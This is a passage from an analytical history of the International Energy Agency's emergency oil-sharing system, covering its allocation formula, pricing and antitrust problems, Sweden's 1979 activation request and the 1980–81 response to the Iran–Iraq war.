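Because the reserve commitment depends on net imports, a country that imports little oil has only a small share of the gap to fill.

Suppose the group has three members. A uses 10 mb/d and imports 2 of it. B uses 10 and C uses 5, and both import all their oil. An embargo cuts B's supply by 2.5 mb/d. The group has lost 10 percent of its normal 25 mb/d, which is enough for the general trigger.

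| mb/d | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 10.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| Permitted consumption | 9.30 | 9.30 | 4.65 | 23.25 |
| Share of the gap | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| Supply right | 9.21 | 8.86 | 4.43 | 22.50 |
| Oil available after the embargo | 10.00 | 7.50 | 5.00 | 22.50 |
| Result | gives 0.79 | receives 1.36 | gives 0.57 | |

Sharing reduces B's loss from 25 percent of its supply to about 11 percent. B absorbs 7 points of the remaining loss by using less oil and takes the rest from its reserves. C ends up with the same percentage loss as B, although nobody embargoed it. A loses only 8 percent because it has few imports and therefore a small reserve commitment.

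Under the selective trigger, the other members replace the affected member's losses beyond the first 7 percent, in proportion to their own consumption. If the Governing Board had blocked the general trigger but left the selective one in force, B would have absorbed 0.7 mb/d and received 1.8 mb/d. A would have given up 1.2 mb/d and C 0.6 mb/d, by any means they chose. B would have been better off than under the general trigger, because it would have received more oil and kept its reserves.

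The result also depends on which countries lose the oil. Suppose the same 2.5 mb/d disappears from the world market, so that every importer loses about 15 percent of its imports. The amount a country gives or receives is then 7 percent of the group's consumption, multiplied by the difference between the country's share of the group's imports and its share of the group's consumption. This amount does not depend on the size of the loss, as long as the loss is between 7 and 12 percent of the group's consumption.

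| Oil received (+) or given up (−), mb/d | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trigger, B loses 2.5 | −0.79 | +1.36 | −0.57 |
| Selective trigger, B loses 2.5 | −1.20 | +1.80 | −0.60 |
| General trigger, all importers lose 15 percent | −0.49 | +0.33 | +0.16 |

In the last case, much less oil changes hands, and C receives oil instead of giving it up. The formula also moves little oil in Kempermann's five-country example in GAO's 1981 audit, less than 2 percent of what the group has left, but the country that needs no imports still gives up 7 percent of its supply.

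Members of the European Communities would then have adjusted their supply rights among themselves under a European scheme that also covered France before it joined the IEA. Article 11 gave countries outside both systems a modest assurance that IEA members would not aim to increase their share of the world's oil in an emergency.

### Using less and drawing on reserves

According to the IEA history, it would be hard to tell how well demand restraint worked, and members disagreed about whether gentler measures, such as publicity campaigns, counted.

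A government could also avoid the cut by using reserves instead, which Article 16 allows if the member holds more than the treaty requires. The United States came to depend on this option. In early 1981 the new administration withdrew most standby conservation programmes and gave up controls on oil allocation, and GAO thought it "highly doubtful" that the country could still meet its obligations. By 1984 the administration planned to let higher prices reduce demand and to sell oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock. Many other members thought it wrong to rely on prices alone, according to GAO's 1985 report. American officials replied that governments might delay rationing because voters would hate it.

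The treaty does not require members to draw on their reserves. A member's share of the gap is used only to calculate its supply right, and a country can save more oil and keep its stocks without changing that right. But the formula assumes that the reserves are usable, which was doubtful. The IEA's definition included oil that companies needed for normal operations, such as the contents of refinery tanks and the oil at the bottom of storage tanks. IEA officials told GAO that this definition was a political compromise, because some governments did not want to pay for more storage or make companies pay for it. The National Petroleum Council, an American advisory body, estimated that only 23 of the 153 days of reserves that the United States reported in 1976 were true reserves.

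In the example, a 90-day reserve would give B 900 million barrels, enough to replace the whole 2.5 mb/d for 360 days without help from A or C. If only 15 percent of it were usable, as in the American estimate, it would last 54 days. The need for sharing depended heavily on how much of its reserve each country could use.

### How the oil would have moved

Governments had signed the treaty, but companies owned or controlled most of the oil, and neither the treaty nor the Board's decisions bound them. The IEA therefore planned to rely on voluntary action first and to use government orders only for what was left. Its procedure had three stages, which could overlap:

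1. Companies would rearrange their own deliveries, knowing which countries were entitled to oil and which owed it.
2. Companies would offer to supply or receive specific amounts at the IEA's request. A team of oil company experts in Paris would match the offers, and the executive director would approve them.
3. If this was not enough, governments would order companies to ship the oil.

In the third stage, the executive director would first consult the industry about the remaining imbalance, and governments would hear why companies had declined to help. The Standing Group on Emergency Questions could then decide that orders were necessary, and its decision would bind the governments concerned.

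The process would have run in monthly cycles. The IEA history estimates that redirected oil would have taken "some weeks" to reach its new destinations, and balancing every country's supply could have taken the three months that Lantzke had mentioned. In the meantime, an embargoed country would have had to rely on its own reserves.

In the 1983 test, the companies' own rearrangements removed half of the imbalances between countries, and voluntary offers removed almost all of the rest. But no oil moved and nobody paid for any. GAO found that 10 of the 14 American companies that made offers had either assumed that the government would spread the burden fairly among competitors or had said beforehand that they would need it to. These ten accounted for 88 percent of the net amount the American companies offered.

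The companies set this condition because one that sent oil abroad could lose customers at home to a rival that had kept its own. Every member except the United States had, or was setting up, a programme for sharing the burden among domestic companies. The American energy secretary argued in 1984 that companies could replace the oil they gave up by bidding for government stocks or buying on the open market. When GAO asked the companies that year, seven of the fifteen that replied said they would not, or probably would not, volunteer oil without a new government programme. These seven accounted for about 55 percent of the crude oil imported by the American companies that reported to the IEA. Six others, with about 35 percent, said they would or probably would.

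Government orders to supply oil could also have run into problems. Under American regulations from 1979, a company did not have to obey such an order unless the buyer agreed in advance to settle disputes by arbitration or a similar procedure. A buyer could refuse to agree, for instance because its own government capped prices. The American authorities would then have had to either force the sale and probably be sued, or fail to meet their obligation to the IEA.

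The major companies handled 75 percent of internationally traded crude oil in 1973 but 42 percent by the end of 1979, according to GAO. Direct contracts between governments grew by about half in 1979, to 5.8 million barrels a day. These contracts could restrict where the oil went, and Alm thought they raised "serious questions" about whether sharing would work (*Energy Supply Interruptions and National Security*, 1981). The IEA Secretariat was less worried by June 1981, because most of this oil seemed to end up in the companies' supply systems anyway.

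### The price of shared oil

Article 10 bases the price of shared oil on "the price conditions prevailing for comparable commercial transactions". The treaty doesn't define "comparable", and in a crisis oil sold under an old contract can be far cheaper than a cargo sold that day on the spot market. In 1975 the IEA chose contract prices over spot prices, and its manual said that nobody should make abnormal profits from an emergency.

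This rule became hard to defend after the Iranian revolution, when, according to the industry, oil was available only at spot prices. The companies wanted the rule removed. The American government agreed, but some other members feared that spot pricing would make their crude oil much more expensive.

GAO's *Determination Of Oil Price In The International Emergency Sharing System* (1982) describes how the disagreement spread to the planning of the 1983 test. Most governments and companies wanted to include prices because they doubted that anyone could allocate oil without knowing what it would cost. The United States and West Germany objected that companies would not bargain realistically with no money at stake, and that invented prices might become a precedent. Supporters of including prices replied that companies might also behave unrealistically over volumes, so the first objection applied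 to the rest of the test too. The reply was reasonable, but the members could not agree. The test went ahead without prices, so its good results are weak evidence of how the system would work in a real emergency.

The State Department told GAO that sharing could work only at market prices. It argued that companies would not volunteer oil for less, and that no government could justify selling oil cheaply abroad during a shortage at home. It saw the system as a guarantee of access to essential volumes of oil, not as "a channel of foreign aid".

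The Governing Board moved towards this view in December 1983. It deleted the preference for contract prices and the reference to abnormal profits, and said that comparable transactions could include any type of market transaction. According to GAO, a price could now fall anywhere between an old contract price and the highest spot price of the crisis. In October 1994 the Board added that the buyer and seller would negotiate the price, while governments kept control of their price policies.

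These changes made companies more likely to offer oil, but they did not ensure that anyone would buy it. About half of the members controlled oil prices even in normal times. Importers would lose money on every barrel they accepted if their government did not let them pass on their costs. The Secretariat proposed that a country should lose its right to oil if it kept refusing a price that the IEA's arbitration centre considered fair, but the members did not adopt this. The centre could act only if both sides agreed, and it did not deal with disputes during price negotiations.

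Market pricing also changed what "equal sacrifice" meant. If the price in the three-country example doubles from $20 to $40 a barrel, B pays A's and C's companies about $54 million a day for its 1.36 mb/d, twice what that oil cost before the embargo. The formula would still share the shortage fairly, but B, which had lost the oil, would pay the full crisis price for the oil it received from the others.

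### Legal risks for the companies

Sharing oil would have required competing companies to exchange information about their supplies and arrange who sold oil to whom. Antitrust law exists largely to prevent this. In the United States, private parties could sue for three times their losses, and companies delayed some of the IEA's early preparations until they had legal protection.

Congress gave the oil companies a legal defence in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975, but set strict conditions on meetings, records and the exchange of data. Twenty American antitrust monitors took turns at the 1980 test, with four or five present at a time, and the company experts could not meet even in small groups without one. The companies found this burdensome, but GAO preferred it to leaving them to divide up the oil on their own, as they had in 1973.

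The American protection expired every few years, and Congress sometimes renewed it late. The IEA history records worries about this even during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, although the renewal came in time. The protection also did not cover companies outside the IEA's reporting group, which accounted for about a third of the country's oil supply. In Europe, companies relied on a letter from the European Commission until 1983, when they received a formal exemption from the competition rules.

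Extending the defence would have had drawbacks too. In 1985 the Department of Energy was considering whether to protect companies for some of the ordinary sales they made on their own initiative during an emergency, including from claims for breach of contract. GAO warned that companies might then break contracts to profit from rising prices, which would push prices up further. Without the protection, though, companies would have been more cautious about the first stage of the procedure, which had removed half of the imbalances in the 1983 test.

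The companies had also pointed out that obeying government orders might mean breaking a contract or offending a producing country. Members agreed to consider these effects before issuing orders, but would not accept liability for them.

### Who expected to give

GAO concluded in 1981 that the United States would have to divert imports to other members in most disruptions. The United States would probably owe oil in any worldwide shortage of more than 7 percent, or when another member had lost enough to qualify for help. It would receive oil if it was the target of an embargo, as in 1973.

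The State Department objected that the outcome depended on which supplies failed, and that the United States would usually be entitled to oil if the Western Hemisphere or Africa stopped exporting. But the department conceded that a large enough disruption there was extremely unlikely, and that in the "overwhelming majority" of cases without an embargo the country would owe oil. This follows from the formula because the United States produced more than half of the oil it used, and so had a smaller share of the group's imports than of the group's consumption.

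In 1984 the energy secretary told Congress that the United States was unlikely to owe oil, given its plans for dealing with a disruption. GAO thought this too optimistic because it seemed to assume that companies and consumers would not hoard oil. GAO also noted that another analysis by the same administration had found that the country could owe oil in many cases. The United States had also promised in 1979 and 1980 to sell Israel oil according to the IEA's formula if the general trigger was activated.

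American officials still had reasons to stay in the system. Without it, the United States might have had to compete with its allies for scarce oil, and it might one day be embargoed again. But they told GAO that the system was costly to operate and "somewhat heavyhanded". They wanted to activate it only in a sudden and severe crisis, in which every member would readily accept its obligations. The United States, which had by far the most votes, therefore wanted a much stricter condition than the treaty's 7 percent shortfall.

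The countries expected to receive oil were those that depended heavily on imports and any that exporters singled out. They could not be sure that other members would share. In October 1990, *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil*, an article in the trade magazine *Oil & Gas Journal*, described members' willingness to share as "a perpetual question".

### Would sharing have changed anything?

Horwich and Weimer (1988), in *The Economics of International Oil Sharing*, observed that nobody outside the IEA had systematically evaluated the sharing plan before the study behind their article. The economists Douglas Bohi and Michael Toman, of the American research institute Resources for the Future, had already reported in its magazine *Resources* in the mid-1980s that sharing was unlikely to distribute oil differently from the market.

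If shared oil sells at the market price, a buyer in B willing to pay it could have bought oil without the IEA. A seller in A can also replace what it has sold by buying more on the market, as the American energy secretary suggested companies do. The system then adds paperwork to trades that would have happened in some form anyway. If shared oil sells below the market price, buyers want more of it but companies have no reason to offer any, so governments have to issue orders that the companies may fight in court.

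There is good evidence for both halves of this argument. In 1973 the oil companies spread the losses from even a selective embargo fairly evenly, without a treaty formula. As *Oil & Gas Journal* put it in *IEA's Weakening System*, "Isolated shortages don't occur in a working market". Once the market has spread a loss across all importers, the formula has little oil left to reallocate, as in Kempermann's example. The IEA examined its members' price policies between 1978 and 1982 and found that three countries faced serious supply difficulties because their price controls kept importers from recovering the cost of spot oil. Sharing at market prices would not have solved this, because the importers would still have sold at a loss.

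The argument is weaker when the market is not working. According to GAO, there were times during the Iranian disruption and early in the Iran–Iraq war when little or no oil was for sale on the spot market at any price. Bohi and Toman acknowledged this, but expected the larger spot market of the 1980s to hold up better. Exporters could also forbid their customers to resell oil to an embargoed country, and frightened governments could ban exports. In such cases, a promise to supply oil would be valuable even if the buyer had to pay the market price. The treaty allows a member to supply its share "directly or indirectly", so A could keep the cargoes it was not allowed to resell and send B other oil instead.

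Sharing therefore made most sense as protection against an embargo that the market could not get around, which the founders had feared in 1974. Bohi and Toman thought this danger had become less important as the oil market grew more flexible. For a general shortage, the economists' objection seems largely right about reallocating oil, which would have come late and changed little.

It does not apply to the compulsory cut in consumption. In the three-country example, a 7 percent cut reduces the group's demand by 1.75 mb/d, or 70 percent of the oil lost, which would hold down the price for everyone. Bohi and Toman themselves wanted members other than the United States to commit to effective demand restraint, alongside American stock releases. They suspected that the existing plan, however ineffective, had helped prevent such an agreement.

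## The oil shortage of 1979–1981 and Sweden's request

The sharing system faced its first real crisis four years after the members signed the treaty. Strikes and political unrest disrupted Iran's oil industry through the autumn of 1978, and in December its exports virtually stopped. Iran was one of the three main exporters in the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). According to the IEA history, OPEC produced about 38 of the 52 mb/d consumed that year outside the centrally planned economies.

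### How much oil was missing

Estimates of the loss differ, partly because some count production and others exports. Brookings' *What Iran's 1979 revolution meant for US and global oil markets* puts the fall in Iranian production at 4.8 mb/d by January 1979. The US Department of Energy's *Iranian petroleum supply disruption* puts the loss at about 6 mb/d for the first quarter. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Selected Diplomatic Posts*, sent to American embassies in late February, reported that the world market had lost 5 mb/d and that increases by other producers had reduced the shortfall to about 2 mb/d.

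The net loss of 2 mb/d was too small to activate the general trigger. It was just under 4 percent of the 52 mb/d, and the Secretariat's usual method assumed that members lost the same proportion as the world. Even if members had borne the whole loss, it would have been only about 5 percent of their consumption. Without the extra production, the loss would have been 5 mb/d, or almost 10 percent of the 52 mb/d, and the calculated shortfall would probably have passed the 7 percent threshold. Whether members had to share oil therefore depended on how much exporters outside the agreement chose to produce. GAO credited Saudi Arabia and other producers with sparing the IEA a "painful decision".

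The selective trigger was a more realistic prospect. Early in the crisis, *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to President Carter* warned that a badly affected member might try to activate sharing if the oil companies did not redistribute enough oil themselves. After talks with the Dutch, Japanese, British and other governments that relied heavily on Iran, Schlesinger thought this unlikely in the near future. According to the IEA history, the Secretariat's assessment showed by March that some members had lost more than 7 percent, but the Secretariat made no finding.

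The 2 mb/d figure was a forecast, and some of the IEA's own papers cast doubt on it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *A Crisis of Oil Information*, a journalistic account that draws on internal memoranda, reports that the Carter administration was telling Congress about a 2 mb/d world shortage in the spring of 1979 while it had access to IEA reports that showed no significant shortage. The shortage may still have been real, because the IEA's monthly data were then overestimating the available oil by about as much as the supposed loss.

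### A promise to use 5 percent less

In its telegram, the United States proposed that the members cut their demand for oil together. It argued that companies would not draw down their stocks far enough to cover the gap, and that leaving the adjustment to prices would bring inflation and probably a recession. Each government would choose its own measures, "voluntary to the extent feasible and mandatory to the extent needed". The telegram does not mention the sharing system.

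Lantzke had already suggested something similar to a committee of member governments on 19 February, and a majority had supported it. But the deputy secretary of state, Warren Christopher, told President Carter to expect resistance from West Germany and Japan. The Germans preferred to let higher prices reduce demand, since they could afford them more easily than most countries. The Japanese feared that they could save oil only by cutting supplies to industry.

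The Governing Board met on 1 and 2 March 1979 and agreed that members would reduce their demand on the world market by about 2 mb/d, or 5 percent of their consumption. It set no national quotas. Each government was to treat the figure as "guidance", although the Board expected the policies to have equivalent results in every country. In the text that the IEA later published, the governments stated that they were expressing their "firm political determination" and not making legally binding commitments. The Board also expected oil companies to help distribute oil fairly, which was an informal version of part of what the treaty would have organised after a finding.

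Ministers confirmed the pledge in May and extended it into 1980, but acknowledged that governments needed to do more to carry it out. Some delegations wanted mandatory measures because they did not believe voluntary ones would be enough.

The members missed the target. According to GAO, the United States and a few others did better, but the rest had reduced their expected consumption by an average of only 2.6 percent by the end of 1979. The State Department called this judgement unduly critical and replied that savings had reached about 1.5 mb/d, or roughly 3.5 percent of consumption, by the fourth quarter. The two figures are compatible if the savings grew during the year. But in a March 1981 speech, one of the department's own officials had said that the decision "was not effective" and noted that it did not bind governments.

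Even these savings probably overstate what the pledge achieved. Governments measured them against their expected consumption, but the price of oil roughly doubled during 1979, which would have reduced consumption without any pledge. In October the Board was still discussing how to measure the results. According to the IEA history, the pledge fell short because it set a target for the group, which left no single government answerable for missing it. The agency avoided this mistake in 1991 by specifying each country's contribution.

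Some governments also worked against the pledge. The United States temporarily subsidised heating oil imports in 1979, which GAO considered inconsistent with the country's promise to import less. Several members signed contracts directly with exporters at spot-market prices, although the IEA had urged them not to. According to GAO, the IEA reluctantly admitted that it had no mechanism for stabilising the market when the shortage was below 7 percent.

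### Sweden asks for activation

When the ministers met in Paris on 21 and 22 May, the price of oil was rising from about $13 a barrel at the end of 1978 to $25. They concluded that the 2 mb/d shortfall was "still a reality" and saw no sign of improvement for 1980. Immediately afterwards the Governing Board met again, with officials rather than ministers, to consider a request from Sweden.

Sweden had asked for the selective trigger to be activated, saying it had lost more than 7 percent of its supply. As of the end of 1994, this was the only formal request any member had made. The IEA history says that the Board found "insufficient support" for activation. The Board sent the case back to the Secretariat and told it to examine the case further and ask the oil companies for their views on the situation and the measures Sweden wanted.

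The wording suggests that the Secretariat had not made a finding before the Board met. Sweden therefore needed a majority in favour of sharing, not just enough allies to prevent a blocking vote. The Board may not have counted votes. GAO knew of only one formal vote in the agency's first seven years, and reported that the Board otherwise worked by consensus, with the chairman judging whether a proposal had enough support.

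It is hard to establish who held back, because the IEA history names no governments and, according to GAO, the Board kept no transcripts of its meetings. The Swiss Federal Council's *Internationale Energie-Agentur, Ministerkonferenz, Paris, 21./22.5.1979; Delegation, Instruktionen* (1979) shows that Switzerland authorised its delegation to support the decisions it expected from the ministers, because it considered international energy solidarity very important. But supporting a general statement about solidarity is much easier than sending oil, and the published summary does not mention Sweden.

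David Howell, Britain's energy secretary, answered questions in the House of Commons the day after he chaired the ministerial meeting. Hansard's *HC Deb 23 May 1979 vol 967 cc1049-53* (1979) records that when he was asked when he expected the trigger to operate, he replied that the Board was examining Sweden's application. He said it would decide whether to bring in "the whole apparatus of international allocation" or to make sure that suppliers helped Sweden with its particular difficulties. Howell did not say which he preferred, but the Board had already started on the second.

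The rest of the exchange shows that Howell was already under pressure at home over oil exports, and a treaty order to send more oil to Sweden would have been harder to defend. Howell put the world shortfall at about 4 percent and Britain's at 1 percent or less. But David Steel, the Liberal leader, reported diesel shortages of 20 to 25 percent in the south of Scotland, and another member asked Howell to justify exporting 40 percent of North Sea crude while Scottish drivers faced rationing at the pumps. Howell defended the exports, saying that "we all sink or swim together". The exports also helped to pay for other kinds of oil that Britain had to import.

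### How Sweden got its oil

The Secretariat concluded that Sweden's shortage came from special conditions: a severe winter, lower deliveries from the Soviet Union for technical reasons, Swedish price controls and other technical problems. In June, Lantzke found several large oil companies willing to consider helping if the Swedish government asked. The causes of the shortage then eased or disappeared, and the IEA history describes the problem as resolved.

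The price controls seem to have mattered most. GAO reported that the Secretariat had found no real emergency and expected the shortage to correct itself if Sweden took certain steps at home, including raising its price ceilings. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's account, the companies, despite prodding, declined to supply enough oil until Sweden had substantially relaxed its controls. An official of Exxon's international division said that Sweden was asking companies to sell expensive spot-market oil at a loss, and that refusing was the only way they could put pressure on the government.

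This account and the IEA's are consistent if the companies' willingness to help depended on the price. In that case, Sweden got its oil by meeting the suppliers' terms, with the IEA as a go-between, and not because other members recognised a duty to share. This outcome made economic sense, since oil was available to anyone who would pay for it. But a government that had joined a mutual insurance scheme might have expected more than advice to raise its prices.

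### Was the trigger condition met?

The IEA history states that Sweden's shortfall exceeded the 7 percent level, but also that in the end there was "no need to trigger the Sharing System". Its introduction to the crisis says only that the selective trigger "might have been reached" for individual countries.

There is a strong case that the condition was met and that the Secretariat should have acted. Under Article 19, the Secretariat "shall make a finding" when a member has suffered, or can reasonably be expected to suffer, the loss that Article 17 describes. Neither article makes an exception for shortages that a government could have avoided, and Lantzke did not set out his list of excluded causes until June 1980. According to the history, the Secretariat had known since March that some members were above the threshold. It could therefore have made a finding more than two months before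 Sweden asked for one.

Two legal objections weaken this case. First, Article 17 also requires a fall in consumption, and the IEA's history gives no figure for how far Swedish consumption fell. Second, GAO considered the data too unreliable for a confident decision, and Sweden had supplied its own figures. Still, the treaty's standard is what can reasonably be expected, which is lower than certainty, and the IEA has not disputed Sweden's figure in its history.

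The causes that the Secretariat identified do not all support its conclusion either. Only the price controls were clearly Sweden's own doing. A cold winter makes people burn more oil, but it does not reduce deliveries unless ice delays the tankers, so it can explain why Sweden's stocks were low but hardly why its supply had fallen below the previous year's consumption. Lower Soviet deliveries were an ordinary loss of supply from abroad, which the treaty seems to cover.

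Those price controls are the best argument that activation was unnecessary. If other members had been obliged to supply Sweden, they would have protected it from the effects of its own policy, and any government could then have kept prices low at home and made other members cover the resulting shortfall. The IEA's preference at the time for contract prices made this problem worse, because Sweden might have obtained oil cheap enough to sell under its price ceilings, at the expense of the companies that supplied it.

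Activation would also have set a precedent. Other members had lost more than 7 percent too, and GAO says that several came close to activating the system that year. Sweden's request alone involved little oil, because Sweden was a minor consumer and the other members would have had to replace only the part of its loss above 7 percent. Several such requests would have been more serious, especially for governments whose voters were already queueing for petrol.

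But the IEA could judge that there was "no need" only with hindsight. In May 1979 ministers were forecasting continued shortage, and nobody could be sure that the companies would help Sweden. The treaty did not ask the Board to decide whether a member could manage without help. The evidence therefore suggests that the numerical condition was met, or at least that the Secretariat had good grounds for finding that it was. Members then decided that sharing was the wrong remedy for this shortage. They were probably right about the economics, but the founders had designed the trigger to keep members from making that decision case by case.

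### Import ceilings

Over the following year the members tried to make their promises more precise. In December 1979, with oil at $25 to $30 a barrel, ministers corrected the main fault of the March pledge by giving each country its own ceiling on oil imports for 1980. The ceilings were still political commitments, and ministers had set them with the market conditions of the time in mind. By May 1980 all members expected to stay within them.

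In May 1980, ministers added a procedure for future shortages. If the market looked likely to tighten, they would meet at short notice, and if they decided that it was tight, they would use import ceilings and other measures to restrain demand. This condition had no percentage threshold and depended only on the ministers' agreement.

An annex to the decision, which the IEA published in the third volume of its history, states that any change in the ceilings "should not bring about a situation where the sharing system would be triggered". The reason was partly technical, since a country that promised to import less could bring itself closer to a 7 percent shortfall. But the instruction also meant that members were now planning their emergency policies around avoiding activation.

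Ministers at the same meeting concluded that stock movements had played "a significant part" in pushing up prices in 1979. Companies that feared a shortage had bought more oil than they needed when supplies were tight. The ministers therefore set up a system for governments to consult each other and the industry about stocks, and they needed it within months.

### The Iran–Iraq war

The war that broke out between Iraq and Iran in September 1980 blocked all of Iraq's exports, about 3 mb/d, and removed another 1 mb/d from Iran. The combined loss, before counting any increase in production elsewhere, was twice the net loss of early 1979. Turkey, Portugal, Spain, Japan and Italy, among others, had bought much of their oil from Iraq, so the losses were uneven and more than one member might have qualified for the selective trigger.

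The Board met on 1 October, responding much faster than it had in the previous crisis. Consumption was low and stocks were high, so it decided that members could cover the gap from storage. Governments would urge companies and public buyers to avoid "abnormal purchases" on the spot market, and consult them to ensure the group drew enough oil from its stocks in the fourth quarter. The Board specified that none of this required new laws or regulations, and governments were to use their political influence instead.

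Spot prices kept rising, to around $40 by December, a third higher than a few months before. According to GAO's summary, the IEA's review of its measures in late November found that some companies were reluctant, for legal and economic reasons, to move oil to the countries that needed it. It also found that small production increases in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Nigeria would probably not fill the gap, and that members could not rely on their stocks for long. GAO thought conditions in 1981 might still activate the sharing system.

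Ministers responded on 9 December by extending the October measures into the first quarter of 1981 and allowing countries in particular difficulty to consider letting their stocks fall below the 90-day emergency level. They also asked governments to discourage "undesirable purchases" at prices that would add to the pressure on the market. The Secretariat estimated that the measures together would reduce members' demand on the world market in that quarter from 264 to 238 million tons, or by about 2.2 mb/d. This was in addition to the 2 mb/d that members would normally have drawn from stocks in winter.

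### Sharing without the trigger

The most unusual part of the December package was a decision on correcting "serious imbalances" between countries. The Secretariat would work out how much oil each member would have if the group's supply were divided in proportion to past consumption, with some allowance for current needs. It would compare this with what each member was getting. If a country was badly short, the executive director would consult governments and companies, identify where the missing oil might come from and propose a solution to the governments concerned.

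This closely resembled the treaty's allocation system, with the same monthly questionnaires and a similar idea of a fair share, but the threshold and the obligation were different.

| | Selective trigger | Decision of 9 December 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss required | More than 7 percent of supply | A "relatively severe" loss, or dangerously low stocks |
| First step | Secretariat makes a finding | Executive director identifies an imbalance |
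| Next step | Sharing begins unless the Board blocks it | Governments consider the director's proposals |
| What other members owe | The loss above 7 percent | "Full support", with no set amount |
| Purpose | Replacing lost oil | Reducing pressure on prices |

A country could ask for help before it had lost 7 percent, and the director could act without being asked. In return, the country was no longer guaranteed a fixed entitlement. High stocks could also disqualify a country, because the decision did not apply to one that could cover the loss itself.

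According to the IEA history, members explicitly recognised that the measures were partly meant to keep countries from reaching a position that would justify the selective trigger, which the history calls "relatively heavy and costly". This aim was understandable after Sweden's request. If members did not want to share oil under the treaty, it was better to help a country early than to refuse it later. But early help also made it less likely that anyone would find out whether the treaty's system worked.

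The informal arrangement also caused legal problems. Congress had protected American oil companies from antitrust lawsuits on the assumption that they would share oil only in a shortage of at least 7 percent. Companies that took part in the treaty's procedure, though it was cumbersome, knew which law applied to them. GAO questioned whether the protection covered the new arrangement, which it called an "informal sharing system" that might supplant the selective trigger. The State and Energy departments disputed this description, but GAO stood by it. GAO also observed that the United States, and its oil companies in particular, had held back the IEA's efforts to manage stocks and correct imbalances.

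Turkey was the main test of the new approach. It was short of money as well as oil, its stocks were low, and a pipeline closure had cut off supplies. The IEA held consultations and looked for help, but in January 1981 more oil reached Turkey by pipeline before the agency had taken any conclusive action. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether other members would have given up oil at the executive director's request. Turkey had no other solution in view when the pipeline oil arrived, and if it had gone without that oil for a few more months, the IEA might have received a second formal application.

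### Why the second shortage passed

The worst of the shortage was over by January 1981, although the war continued for years. In March the Board found no remaining serious imbalances and kept the December procedure available for later use. Besides the IEA's measures, GAO credited the improvement to a fall in consumption of about 7.5 percent in 1980, caused by slower economic growth, higher prices and earlier energy policies. It also noted that stocks were high, some OPEC countries had raised production, and Iraq and Iran had begun to export more again.

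Two oil analysts, Daniel Badger and Robert Belgrave, examined the episode in *Oil Supply and Price: What Went Right in 1980?* (1982), which the IEA history quotes at length. They thought the oil industry would probably have drawn down its stocks even if the IEA had not asked, because refiners were holding a lot of oil in a weak market and high interest rates made it expensive to keep. But governments also stayed out of the bidding and signalled that companies could use the 90-day reserves, and Badger and Belgrave thought this "did much" to end the crisis by the close of the year.

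The political scientist Robert Keohane drew a broader conclusion from the same events. In *International agencies and the art of the possible* (1982), he argued that international organisations are more important for helping governments reach agreement than for making and enforcing rules. In 1979 and 1980 the IEA negotiated informally with governments and companies, rather than using its formal emergency powers, to restrain demand, spread the shortages fairly and keep stock movements from destabilising the market. Keohane saw this as a sophisticated choice by officials who understood their organisation's limits, and claimed only that such work could increase cooperation "at the margin".

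This is a convincing description of what the agency did. Even the December decision, though written as a rule, mostly specified whom officials should consult. It is less clear whether the bargaining changed the outcome. The IEA relied on persuasion in both phases of the crisis, but the results differed greatly. In 1979 stocks were low and companies were anxious to build them up, so appeals for restraint went against their interests. Members achieved only part of the promised savings, and prices doubled. In late 1980 companies had more oil in storage than they wanted, so what the agency asked of them already made commercial sense.

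The formal system would not have prevented the price rise of 1979 either. The group's supply loss never approached 7 percent, so members were not required to cut consumption, and sharing oil with Sweden would not have lowered the world price. The members had prepared for a large physical shortage, but a smaller one caused severe economic damage. They began to plan for smaller shortages in the reforms of 1981 and 1984.

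## How coordinated stock releases took the place of the trigger

After the price rise of 1979, governments also wanted a response to losses smaller than 7 percent. A working group of all the members, chaired by Lantzke, began to prepare one in February 1981. According to the IEA history, officials called the problem a "mini-crisis" or "creeping crisis", and one name for the proposed remedy was a "simplified sharing system". The response the members eventually adopted had little to do with sharing, and by 1995 they had extended it to losses above 7 percent.

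### A duty to meet

The Governing Board adopted the group's proposal on 10 December 1981. In the text, which the IEA published in the third volume of its history, the Board observed that disruptions below 7 percent had recently damaged members' economies through sharp price increases, and could do so again. It planned to rely mainly on the market to balance supply and demand and distribute scarce oil. Governments would intervene only where the market did not work well enough, and in a "light-handed and flexible" way.

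The main new obligation was for the Board to meet promptly if the Secretariat's assessment indicated that a disruption might cause serious economic damage. The treaty required such a meeting only for losses above its thresholds. The Board would then decide "what action, if any, is necessary". The decision lists the measures that members had already tried in 1979 and 1980, such as discouraging panic purchases, switching to other fuels and using stocks. Whatever the Board agreed would apply to all members, but each government would choose its own methods.

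The decision also let the executive director request the emergency questionnaires without a finding, which is how the agency obtained its data in August 1990. The decision therefore made it easier to learn about a crisis, but it did not commit anyone to respond. "Serious economic damage" has no numerical definition, and a government that agreed there was a crisis could still reject every measure on the list.

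### Washington's stocks and its allies'

The members thought oil stocks were the most promising measure on the list. The Secretariat argued in 1984 that a release would add oil to the market at once and calm buyers who feared a shortage. It added that governments would have paid for the oil before the crisis, so the cost would not add to the damage during it. By then governments held much more oil than when they founded the agency. But the members disagreed about who should hold stocks and whether to use them at the start of a crisis or save them for later.

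Donald Hodel, the US energy secretary, told Congress in February 1984 that the best policy in a major disruption was ordinarily to sell large volumes from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve immediately. He added that "the marketplace needs to know in advance that this is our general policy". According to GAO, this statement reassured allies who had doubted that the United States would do anything to reduce its demand except let prices rise.

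Most of the allies preferred to start with demand restraint. As Bohi and Toman reported in *Resources*, many did not want to pay for larger stocks and thought the small amounts they could hold would make no difference. West Germany and Japan had significant reserves, but they produced almost no oil and wanted to keep their stocks as a last resort. American officials already suspected that governments would put off rationing, and in September 1984 Allen Wendt of the State Department doubted that regulation would work.

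The Americans also worried about paying for everyone else's protection. Oil from the reserve would lower the world price, so a country with a third of the world's oil imports would receive only about a third of the savings from a release it alone had paid for. If its allies bought oil for their own stocks at the same time, they could cancel out the effect on the price. Hodel said that if the United States drew on its reserve while its allies were reluctant to use theirs, "we'd be making a partial gift to them".

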